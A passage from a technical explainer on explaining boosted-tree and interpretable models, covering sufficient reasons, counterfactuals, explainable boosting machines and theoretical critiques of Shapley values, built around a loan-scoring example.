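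The guarantee covers the decision but not the score. For the accepted applicant, "high income" fixes the score at −0.2, while "no missed payments" allows it to rise to 0.2, closer to the cutoff of 0.5. Chagas and colleagues measured the size of this effect on four datasets, explaining 100 rows from each class. The table gives the average number of features in a reason. For the positive class, it also gives the model's average probability for the explained rows and the average of the lowest probability each reason allows.

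| Dataset | Features | Reason length, negative class | Reason length, positive class | Probability of explained rows | Lowest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 6.48 | 3.52 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 14 | 7.35 | 4.86 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 3.21 | 3.30 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Spambase | 57 | 12.45 | 13.25 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

A reason can therefore be valid for a confident prediction and also cover rows the model is nearly undecided about. To avoid this, Chagas and colleagues drop a feature only if the score stays above a chosen minimum. Requiring 75 percent of the original score on the positive Spambase rows raised the guaranteed probability from 0.52 to 0.89 and the length of the reasons from 13 to 19 features. For 1 to 34 percent of rows, depending on the dataset and class, a different reason of the same length gave a stronger guarantee.

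A reason with 13 conditions is hard for a person to use. Computation is another limit, because in principle the solver has to rule out every combination of leaves that could reverse the decision. A default LightGBM model with 100 trees of 31 leaves has 31^100 combinations, though most of them require contradictory conditions. Chagas and colleagues do not say how many trees their models had, so their tests show that the method can handle tables with up to 57 features, but not how large a model it can handle.

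A test that needs less computation handles each tree separately. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses it for boosted trees with yes/no features. Given the fixed values, the test adds up the worst output each tree could produce. If the total leaves the decision unchanged, the fixed values are guaranteed to be sufficient. The test can be too strict, because one tree's worst case may require a low income and another's a high income, which no applicant can have at once. The reason may therefore include features that aren't needed.

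### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a row that would reverse the decision. The lender would accept the refused applicant with either a high income, which would make the score −0.2, or no missed payments, which would make it 0.2.

Shapley values would not have shown that either change alone is enough. The applicant needs the score to fall by 0.7 to be accepted. Removing the missed payments lowers it by 1.0, and raising the income lowers it by 1.4. But someone who read the attributions of 0.45 and 0.55 as the gains from fixing each problem would conclude that neither change is enough. This reading is wrong because attributions divide up the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, while counterfactuals measure how the score changes when this applicant's features change.

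Counterfactuals also depend on how close the applicant is to a threshold. Suppose a low income means less than €25,000. Two applicants with missed payments, one earning €24,500 and the other €9,000, reach the same leaves, so they get the same score and the same Shapley values. But the first needs €500 more a year to reach the threshold, while the second needs €16,000 more.

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are closely related. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, define a necessary reason as a smallest set of features whose change can reverse the decision. The refused applicant has one sufficient reason with two features and two necessary reasons with one feature each. The accepted applicant with a clean record and a high income has two sufficient reasons with one feature each and one necessary reason with two features, since only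 losing both advantages would lead to refusal. *ASTERYX* (2022) finds sufficient reasons and counterfactuals with one solver. It combines the model, the applicant's values and the opposite decision, which together are contradictory. A smallest set of values that causes the contradiction is a sufficient reason, and a smallest set whose removal resolves it is a counterfactual.

### Searching for the smallest change

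Finding the nearest row with a different decision is difficult for tree models. Their output is constant within each box of feature values and jumps at the edges, so a search has no slope to follow. There may also be too many boxes to check one by one.

In 2017, Gabriele Tolomei and colleagues proposed feature tweaking, an approximate method for random forests. In each tree that votes to refuse the applicant, it finds every path that ends in acceptance. For each path, it moves any of the applicant's values that fail a test slightly past the threshold. It then runs each altered row through the whole forest, keeps those that the forest accepts, and returns the one closest to the original. A forest of 100 trees with 31 leaves each gives up to about 3,000 candidates. Since each candidate is built from a single path, the method can miss a smaller change that combines parts of several paths.

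Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019), in *Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles*, explain why this does not carry over to gradient boosting. Each tree in a forest predicts a class, but a boosted tree outputs a correction to the earlier trees' predictions, so its leaves don't correspond to acceptance or refusal. As a first step, they looked at AdaBoost, an older kind of boosting whose trees predict classes. In two models of 100 trees, the early trees had the largest weights, so they suggested searching only those, as a research plan rather than a finished method.

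Exact methods translate the model into formulas, as when computing sufficient reasons, and then use a solver to find the closest row that the model accepts. Axel Parmentier and Thibaut Vidal formulated this search in 2021 as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They reported optimal answers for large tree ensembles within seconds. These answers are optimal only for the chosen measure of distance, so an analyst still has to decide, for example, how many euros of income count as much as one missed payment.

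### Changes a person could make

The nearest row may be no use to the applicant because, like the rows that free shuffling creates, it may describe someone who could not exist. Parmentier and Vidal limit this problem by adding an isolation forest, which detects unusual rows, to the program. This steers the solver toward rows that resemble real data.

A counterfactual row can also be realistic but impossible for the applicant to reach. An applicant can't become younger or undo a payment missed last year, although the record may eventually expire. The search can hold such features fixed or let them change in only one direction. Features that change together are harder to handle. Another degree takes years, so a counterfactual that adds one should also raise the applicant's age. If a higher income would also make missed payments less likely, the search needs a causal model to include both effects.

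Solvers also tend to return changes that only just cross a threshold. An applicant told to earn €25,000 might do so and still be refused because the lender has retrained the model and the threshold is now €26,000. Requiring a score well below the cutoff gives some protection. In the loan example, raising the income leaves a margin of 0.7 and clearing the missed payments leaves 0.3. None of these conditions ensures that the change would make the applicant more likely to repay, since the model may rely on a feature that is correlated with repayment but doesn't cause it.

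### Tracing a prediction to training rows

Some methods attribute a prediction to the training rows instead of the features. Geertsema and Lu (2023) prove in *AXIL* that when a boosted model minimises squared error, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets, provided the tree structure stays fixed. Suppose the lender has 100 past loans, 20 of them unpaid, and the first tree puts ten unpaid loans in one leaf. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction for that leaf is 0.9 times the overall average plus 0.1 times the leaf's average. Each of those ten loans therefore has a weight of 0.9/100 + 0.1/10 = 0.019, each of the other 90 has 0.009, and the weighted sum is 0.28, as before. Later trees can make some weights negative. A weight shows how much the prediction would change if that row's target rose by one, not what would happen if the lender deleted the row and retrained. Geertsema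 and Lu tested deletion separately on 20 regression datasets. Removing the rows with the largest AXIL weights and retraining changed the predictions more than any other method's ranking did on 14 datasets, and tied statistically for the best on four more. Computing the weights for ten predictions from a model trained on a million rows took 11.8 seconds. The exact result does not cover classifiers trained with the usual log loss, which include most default and fraud models, because their starting score is the log-odds of the average, which isn't a weighted sum of the targets.

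## Models built to be readable

A lender can avoid post-hoc explanation by restricting the model's form during training so that a person can read all of it and see directly what it computes. The restriction may reduce accuracy, and some of these models are harder to read than they look.

### Additive models with pair terms

A generalised additive model adds up one function per feature. *Glass-box* is a common name for readable models, and *DNAMite* (2024), a paper on survival analysis, reserves it for models that a collection of simple plots describes completely. An additive model qualifies because each function is a curve. Adding a few functions of two features, which a reader can view as heat maps, gives:

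score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Here β₀ is the baseline, the single-feature functions are main effects, and the others are pair terms. The loan model fits this form exactly, with a baseline of 0.2:

| Applicants | Missed payments | Income | Pair term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, low income | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| Missed payments, high income | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
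| No missed payments, low income | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| No missed payments, high income | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The refused applicant's 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 match the SHAP interaction values, but Shapley values split the last 0.3, the interaction, between the two features. The additive model shows it as a separate term, so the reader can see that part of the refusal depends on having both problems.

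Different terms can produce the same scores. For example, income could contribute ±0.2, missed payments nothing, and the pair term +0.8 for applicants with both problems and −0.2 for everyone else. Each term would still average zero over the 100 applicants. To make the terms unique, the pair term must also average zero over each feature while the other is held fixed. This moves as much as possible into the single-feature curves.

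### Training an explainable boosting machine

The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*, Microsoft's open-source package. An EBM uses gradient boosting, but each tree in the main stage may split on only one feature. All the trees that split on income, for example, add up to a function of income alone, so the software can merge them into one curve.

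Training starts from the average score. The algorithm fits a tree, with two leaves by default, to the current errors using only the first feature, and adds a small fraction of its output to the model. It then updates the errors and does the same with the next feature, returning to the first after the last. In the loan example, a tree on missed payments outputs +0.3 for applicants who have them and −0.2 for the others. With a learning rate of 0.04, InterpretML's default for regression, the algorithm adds +0.012 and −0.008 to their scores. A tree on income then adds ±0.016. Each pass through the features closes 4 percent of the remaining gap, so after 100 passes the curves have reached 98 percent of their final height. Real tables can need up to ten thousand iterations, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

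Rotation and small steps matter most when features are correlated. If two columns hold the same record of missed payments, ordinary boosting may give nearly all the splits to one of them. In a strict rotation, the first column removes 4 percent of the error and the second removes 4 percent of what is left, so they end up with 51 and 49 percent of the effect. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page gives this as the reason for the design. But since February 2024 the default settings have mixed in greedy steps, about ten for every step in rotation. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page warns that greedy steps can improve accuracy but may change the curves. A greedy step favours whichever feature currently offers the largest gain, so it may bring back some of the imbalance.

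The software repeats the training on 16 random samples of the rows and averages the curves, a technique called bagging. Averaging smooths the curves, and the spread among the 16 versions gives an error bar at each point.

The algorithm fits pair terms last. It keeps the curves fixed, ranks every pair of features by how much of the remaining error a quick fit removes, and boosts the best pairs in the same way. In the loan example, the main effects leave a total squared error of 6 over the 100 applicants, and the pair term removes all of it. By default the number of pairs is 0.9 times the number of features, so a table with 20 features gets 18 of its 190 possible pairs. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, and it scores an applicant by looking up one number per term and adding them.

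Neural additive models, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2021, have the same form but use a small neural network for each curve. The original version had no pair terms, so it could not reproduce the loan model exactly. Its closest fit would give the refused applicant 0.9 instead of 1.2, although all four decisions would stay the same.

### Small trees, rule lists and points tables

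Other readable models are short enough to print in full. The loan model reduces to one tree with three leaves, which give −0.2 for a high income, 0.2 for a low income without missed payments, and 1.2 for a low income with missed payments.

Ordinary tree algorithms pick one split at a time, so they can miss an exclusive or, where neither feature helps alone. Optimal tree algorithms, such as GOSDT (2020), compare whole trees and minimise:

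share of rows misclassified + λ · number of leaves

With λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree for an exclusive or has an objective value of 0.04, while a single leaf has 0.51. The algorithm discards a family of trees once a lower bound on their objective values exceeds the value of the best tree so far. The search still becomes slow for deep trees or for numerical features with many possible thresholds.

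A rule list is a chain of if-then-else statements. For the lender's decision, "if missed payments and low income, decline; otherwise accept" is enough. CORELS, a 2017 algorithm from a group that included Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, finds the best list that can be built from a given set of candidate rules and proves that it is the best. A scoring system assigns small whole-number points that a person can add up by hand. The lender would give one point for missed payments and one for a low income, and decline at two. Rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression can produce a poor points table, so Berk Ustun and Rudin search for the whole numbers directly.

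FIGS (2022) builds a sum of a few small trees. At each step it either splits a leaf of an existing tree or starts a new tree, whichever reduces the error most, and it stops at a fixed total number of splits. The method suits data whose features have separate effects. A single tree has to repeat the age split under every leaf to add an independent effect of age, while a sum needs one extra tree.

### Constraints inside LightGBM

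Lenders can use an ordinary boosted model and constrain how its score responds to particular features. In LightGBM, the setting monotone_constraints takes a 1, −1 or 0 for each feature. With −1 on income, a higher income can never raise the risk score if the other features stay the same. Applicants and regulators can rely on this without inspecting the trees.

The default method sets a limit at each split on a constrained feature, halfway between the two children's values. If the low-income side outputs 0.6 and the high-income side 0.2, no later leaf on the low side may go below 0.4 and none on the high side may go above it. This is stricter than necessary, because two leaves need to be in order only if they can apply to applicants who differ in income alone. Microsoft describes two alternatives, "intermediate" and "advanced", that constrain the predictions less but can slow training. LightGBM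 can't constrain categorical features this way, and with linear trees it enforces the constraint on the splits but not on the regressions inside the leaves.

InterpretML advises against imposing monotonic constraints on an EBM during training, because boosting may compensate through a correlated feature, which hides the violation without removing it. For example, if income may only lower the predicted risk, the trees can learn the forbidden pattern from the applicant's rent. LightGBM could plausibly do the same. InterpretML recommends making the feature's curve monotonic after training and leaving out any pair terms that include that feature.

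A second LightGBM setting, interaction_constraints, lists groups of features that may appear together on a tree path. If every feature is in its own group, the boosted model is a generalised additive model, and an analyst can plot it as one curve per feature. If chosen pairs of features are also allowed, the model includes terms for those pairs.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard example of what readable curves can reveal. In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based system trained on the same problem learned a rule that patients with asthma were less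 likely to die.

Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would have sent home the patients who most needed that care. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they chose logistic regression instead because they did not know what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

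Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. It had 46 curves and 10 pair terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana's AAAS abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says the team noticed the chest-pain problem only when it saw these curves, because the old rule-based system had no rule about it. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to raise the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not shift the average risk score.

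Other curves exposed oddities in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The hospitals had coded normal heart rates as 0, and 91 percent of patients had this code.

The case shows that people can find and repair such errors, but the paper does not test whether the repaired model makes better admission decisions. Test data can't settle this, because the test patients also received the intensive care. As Caruana (2022) notes in slides, the unrepaired model scores well on the test set by predicting these patterns, and it would suit an insurer who only wants to forecast deaths. The data also can't show how far to raise the asthma term, so the expert has to choose. A plot of Shapley values for a boosted model would probably have shown the asthma effect too, but the additive model has the advantages that its plots show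 the whole model and that an expert can change one term without changing the others.

### The argument over accuracy

Rudin makes the general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one case in ten, nobody can tell whether to trust it for a particular case. Rudin also argues that complex models often have no accuracy advantage on tables with meaningful columns, partly because people who can read a model notice errors in the data and fix them. For example, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes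 decision when a readable model performs equally well.

The argument about faithfulness is strongest against surrogates such as LIME. For tree models, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly once the value function is fixed, although *DNAMite* calls SHAP inexact. A sufficient reason also comes with a guarantee. Such explanations are correct but leave out most of what the model computes, so part of Rudin's objection still holds. Readable models have a similar weakness in practice, since a company can keep a points table secret, and data scientists sometimes misread even the plots of an additive model.

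On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairwise interactions had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a hospital readmission task, it nearly tied with boosted trees (0.7833 versus 0.7835). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites a 2023 test in which EBMs performed about as well as XGBoost.

Larger and newer comparisons are less favourable. The October 2026 TabArena standings in Cheng and colleagues give these Elo ratings, which set a default random forest at 1,000 in each column:

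| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,368 | 1,375 | 1,451 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 |

The last row is the most relevant for someone who wants a readable result, because an ensemble of EBMs may contain several different sets of pair terms. With default settings, EBMs and LightGBM are rated about the same, at 1,192 and 1,184. Tuning helps LightGBM much more, since LightGBM can use interactions of any order. The gap is larger in regression, but that comparison covers only 13 datasets and its EBM ratings are quite uncertain.

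Elo ratings count wins but not their size. The standings also report how much a model's error would fall, on average, if the best method on each dataset replaced it. This is 21 percent for the ensembled EBM, 17 percent for the ensembled LightGBM and 4 percent for Kumo-Tabular. An EBM's error is only about 4 percent higher than LightGBM's, but both are well behind the pretrained models. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against tuned boosted trees, particularly for classification. It is weaker against the newest models, and a lender would have to measure the difference on its own data.

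### When the curves are not unique

Correlated features limit what a curve can show. If two credit bureaus supply identical records, a model can respond to a missed payment by adding 0.5 to the risk score for each bureau, 1.0 for one and nothing for the other, or 3.0 for one and −2.0 for the other. All three versions make the same predictions, but a reader of the last would conclude that missed payments at the second bureau make an applicant safer. Training in rotation tends to produce the even split, but this comes from the algorithm, not the data.

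Weaker correlation also changes the curves. Suppose the lender's applicants are the correlated group from the Shapley example, where 30 of 100 have both problems. An additive model that reproduces the same scores now gives the refused applicant 0.36 for missed payments, 0.38 for income and 0.16 for the pair, from a baseline of 0.3. The scoring rule has not changed, so differences between two lenders' curves may come only from differences between their customers.

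Models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of the best. Rudin uses such sets to argue for readable models, because a large set is more likely to include a simple one. But a large set also makes it risky to treat any one model's curves as the reasons people default. If two credit bureaus' records agree for almost everyone, one good model may use the first bureau's records and another the second's. An error in the first bureau's file can then lead one model to refuse an applicant whom the other accepts.

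An EBM's error bars reflect only the sampling of rows under one training procedure, so they miss most of the variation among models that perform about equally well. TreeFARMS (2022) lists every small decision tree that is nearly optimal, so an analyst can check whether all of them use a feature or only some do.

### Too many terms to read

Even when its curves are stable, a model can have too many terms to read easily. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, so they showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. They say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient, which is still a lot to read. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) suggests using a lasso to shrink the terms' weights so that the less useful terms drop out.

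Pair terms add more work than a reader might expect from their number, because the reader has to combine the income curve with every heat map that includes income to see what a higher income would do for an applicant. A sufficient reason, a set of values that guarantees the decision, could be a shorter explanation. The smallest one is easy to find for a purely additive model. In the loan model without a pair term, an applicant with a clean record and a high income scores −0.4, which is 0.9 below the cutoff. Changing the payment record can add at most 0.5, and changing the income at most 0.8. The search lets features vary, starting with those that can add least, as long as the total possible increase stays within 0.9. It therefore lets the payment record vary but keeps "high income", since changing both could add 1.3.

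This fails when features interact, because the effect of freeing two features is no longer the sum of their separate effects. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that interactions among even a small fixed number of features make the problem as hard for neural additive models as for general neural networks. In the worst case, the number of checks grows exponentially.

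They offer two ways around this. One assumes the worst case for each term separately, like the tree-by-tree test for boosted models, so the result is always a valid reason but may include unnecessary features. The other applies when interactions are sparse. It merges terms that share features into small separate groups, then finds the smallest reason.

Refaeli and colleagues compared both with greedy search. Like Chagas and colleagues' procedure, this search drops features one at a time, but it uses a verification program for neural networks instead of Z3. They used models with pair terms on nine datasets and let features vary only within a distance of 0.1 from the row, so the guarantees hold only within that distance. The table gives the average share of features in a reason for the sparse models.

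| Dataset | New method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| COMPAS | 19.7% | 31.5% | 23.7% |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

The sparse method gave the shortest reasons on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. On HELOC it averaged 12 minutes per explanation, compared with 50 minutes for the fixed-order greedy search. On models with every possible pair, the worst-case method gave the shortest reasons on only four datasets. Several greedy searches in that test averaged almost exactly an hour, which suggests a time limit, so some of their long reasons may be unfinished.

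These methods need a verification program because each term is a neural network. In an EBM, the worst case of each term can be read from its table, so the first method should run much faster. Higher-order interactions remain difficult. On a bike-rental dataset, raising the limit from two features per term to four increased accuracy from 0.916 to 0.930 but made the search for the smallest reason much harder to finish.

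## What proofs show about feature attribution

Mathematical proof is the most certain kind of evidence about explanation methods. A proof covers every model that meets its assumptions, so it doesn't depend on a sample of datasets or people. But it can't show how often a problem occurs in practice, and each theorem applies only to the question defined in its paper.

### What Shapley's uniqueness theorem settles

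Shapley proved that only one rule has his four properties once the value function is fixed. Analysts who prefer SHAP often cite this proof, but it gives no reason to prefer one value function over another.

The four properties are also a choice. Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power, average a feature's effect over all sets of the other features with equal weight. Nadel and Wettenstein note that these values keep three of the properties but need not sum to the total. Suppose a model scores an applicant 1 if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and compare an applicant who meets all three with a reference applicant who meets none. Each condition has a Shapley value of 1/3. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, because it changes the score for only one of the four sets of the other two conditions. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts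 to asking which properties one prefers.

### Attributions and nearby behaviour

Two of the properties that make Shapley values unique, additivity (which theorists call completeness) and linearity, also have a drawback. Linearity means that the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) considers someone who has only an attribution with these properties and wants to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near a row, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower an applicant's score.

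Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for moderately rich classes of models, a rule that uses a complete and linear attribution to answer a yes-or-no question about a model can't beat guessing in the worst case. The comparison adds the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models where the true answer is yes to its lowest chance over all models where it is no. Guessing yes 70 percent of the time, whatever the model, gives rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and any other fixed probability of guessing yes also gives a total of 1.

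Two small models show why. Both use only income, and the applicant earns €24,000.

| Income | Share of applicants | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €20,000 | 40% | 0.25 | 0 |
| €20,000 to €25,000 (the applicant) | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| €25,000 to €30,000 | 10% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Above €30,000 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

SHAP, path contributions and Break Down all give income a contribution of 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 in both models. Yet a raise of €2,000 lowers the first model's score to 0 and increases the second's to 1.0. The attributions match because the average includes applicants far from this one, whose scores can take any value without affecting what happens at €24,000. Changing those distant scores can therefore produce any attribution alongside either local behaviour. Because the attributions are linear, adding the same terms to both models changes both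 attributions equally, so the example extends to larger models.

The argument requires a model class that can change distant scores without changing nearby ones, and a baseline that gives weight to the distant rows. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet the first condition. Boosted trees can too, since one tree with at most three splits reproduces either model above. A monotone constraint on income would rule out the second model, but an analyst would then know the direction of the effect from the constraint, not from the attribution.

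The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often training on real loan data produces pairs like this one. It also covers only methods whose attributions sum to the difference from the baseline, which excludes LIME, for example. Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

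### Questions that a few predictions can answer

Anyone who can run the model can answer the income question with one more prediction, using the higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorem to describing local behaviour, finding features that a model uses when it should not, and finding changes that would reverse a decision. They conclude that once an analyst has defined the task concretely, running the model many times can work better than complex attribution methods.

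For boosted trees, an analyst can compute exactly how changing a single feature affects the score. The score changes only at the trees' thresholds, and a default LightGBM model has at most 3,000 of them. Even if every split were on income, 3,001 predictions would give the applicant's score at every possible income. Two features with 1,500 thresholds each could need over two million predictions, and for changes to many features at once the analyst needs a solver like those used to find counterfactuals.

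If no tree splits on a forbidden feature, the model ignores it. If some tree does, the analyst can vary the feature on many rows, but finding no change in the predictions for those rows doesn't prove that none exists elsewhere. A question such as "what was the main reason for the refusal?" can't be tested directly until someone defines "main reason".

### Rankings of correlated features

Another theorem concerns the order in which an explanation lists the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches what the particular model does. A stable ranking stays the same across equally good models, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. (This is a different sense of completeness from the one above.)

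The proof takes four lines, and Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified it. Its only assumption is a form of the Rashomon effect. For example, a lender might have two equally accurate models that rely mainly on different credit bureaus. A complete ranking must put one bureau first, and a stable ranking must put the same bureau first for both models, so the ranking is wrong for one of the models.

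The lender must either explain only the model in use and accept that the order may change after retraining, or average attributions over many retrained models and report the two bureaus as tied. The first option is enough for the refused applicant, and the second is better for an analyst studying the data. For boosted trees, the paper derives that attributions within a correlated pair can differ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5 when the correlation ρ is 0.9. That formula relies on a simplified account of training, and the paper adjusts it to fit experiments, but the four-line proof doesn't depend on the formula.

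### When a feature that cannot matter gets the credit

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. They found models in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and others in which a relevant feature gets zero.

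Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with two yes/no features and four equally common rows. The last row is the one to explain.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 and feature 2 makes no difference. Feature 1 alone is therefore a sufficient reason, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. It is 1 among rows where feature 1 is 1, and 1.25 among rows where feature 2 is 1. The contributions in the two possible orders are:

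| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 revealed first | +0.25 | 0 |
| Feature 2 revealed first | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.25 |

Feature 2 gets all the credit even though it can't change the output, which feature 1 has already fixed. This credit comes from the ordering in which feature 1 is still unknown, because feature 1 could then be 0, which would make feature 2 matter a great deal. The loan model's +0.15 for missed payments when income is high is a milder case.

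An irrelevant feature can even get the largest Shapley value. The main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) is a model that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of three other features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the other three zeros guarantee it. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12.

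Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features on each of the 16 possible rows. The last column of the table shows their failure counts divided by the total number of rows.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Share of all rows |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
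| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The last column is the better guide to a single explanation, and it shows that the most serious failure is rare. Neither column gives a rate for real models, because the census counts every function equally and most of them have far more complex interactions than a trained credit model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, also from 2023, proves that for any number of yes/no features there are functions whose Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but it doesn't show how common such functions are.

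*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the counterexamples are too small to matter. It argues that no one can compute exact Shapley values for the complex classifiers used in practice, and that the many small counterexamples are enough evidence. This argument is weak for boosted trees because TreeSHAP computes their exact values quickly. The slow step for these models is determining which features are relevant.

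### Repairs and a defence

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function. Their main proposal is:

*v*(*S*) = 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature example, feature 1 now gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. With this value function, a feature provably gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The contributions are never negative and always sum to 1, so they no longer show how high the score is or which features lowered it.

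A fix that takes less computation is to run the ordinary SHAP software on a yes/no version of the model, which outputs 1 when the model's prediction matches its prediction for the applicant and 0 when it doesn't. On six small trees with 112 possible rows, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. But this fix isn't guaranteed to work, because Marques-Silva and Huang's counterexamples are also yes/no functions.

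Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compare the first repair with SHAP on larger models. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, where 1 is a perfect match. Average agreement was between 0.05 and 0.43 on three boosted-tree models, and 0.84 on a small decision tree. They conclude that the two methods have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the small tree. For the boosted trees, they used SHAP's general-purpose sampling methods instead of TreeSHAP. Their tool also checks sufficiency only on a sample of rows, so it may treat a set of features as sufficient because the sample contains no exception.

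Ordinary Shapley values can be defended as answering a different question. In the example, learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 if feature 1 is unknown. The value of 0.25 correctly averages what learning feature 2 adds to the expected output. It is wrong only if used to identify which feature secured the output. Refused applicants usually want to know about the decision, so the critics' objection has force for them. An analyst who wants to know why a score is far from the average can still use the ordinary values.

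### Why a list of numbers cannot hold an interaction

The repaired value function gives the refused applicant 0.5 for missed payments and 0.5 for income, because only the two together guarantee refusal. An accepted applicant with a clean record and a high income also gets 0.5 for each, although either fact alone guarantees acceptance. The two applicants therefore get identical scores, even though changing one fact would reverse the refusal and reversing the acceptance would require changing both.

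Ordinary Shapley values lose the same information. A hypothetical second lender starts from the same baseline of 0.2 and adds the features' effects: +0.45 for missed payments or −0.30 for a clean record, and +0.55 for a low income or −0.55 for a high one. The refused applicant scores 1.2 at both lenders and gets the same attributions, 0.45 and 0.55. But for an applicant with missed payments and a high income, clearing the record would lower the score by 0.75 at the second lender and not at all at the first.

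No rule for dividing credit among features can preserve all the information in the value function. With 20 features and a fixed baseline, a value function has 1,048,575 free numbers, one for each non-empty set of features, but an attribution has only 20. Many different value functions must therefore produce the same attribution. Including all pairwise interactions adds 190 numbers, still far too few to determine the value function.

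An analyst can measure what an attribution list leaves out by comparing the effects it implies with the true ones. For the refused applicant, the list implies that missed payments alone would raise the expected score by 0.45 and income alone by 0.55, but the true figures are 0.30 and 0.40. If the gap were zero for every set of features, the list would be a full description. Large gaps indicate that the features work in combination.

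### What exact answers cost

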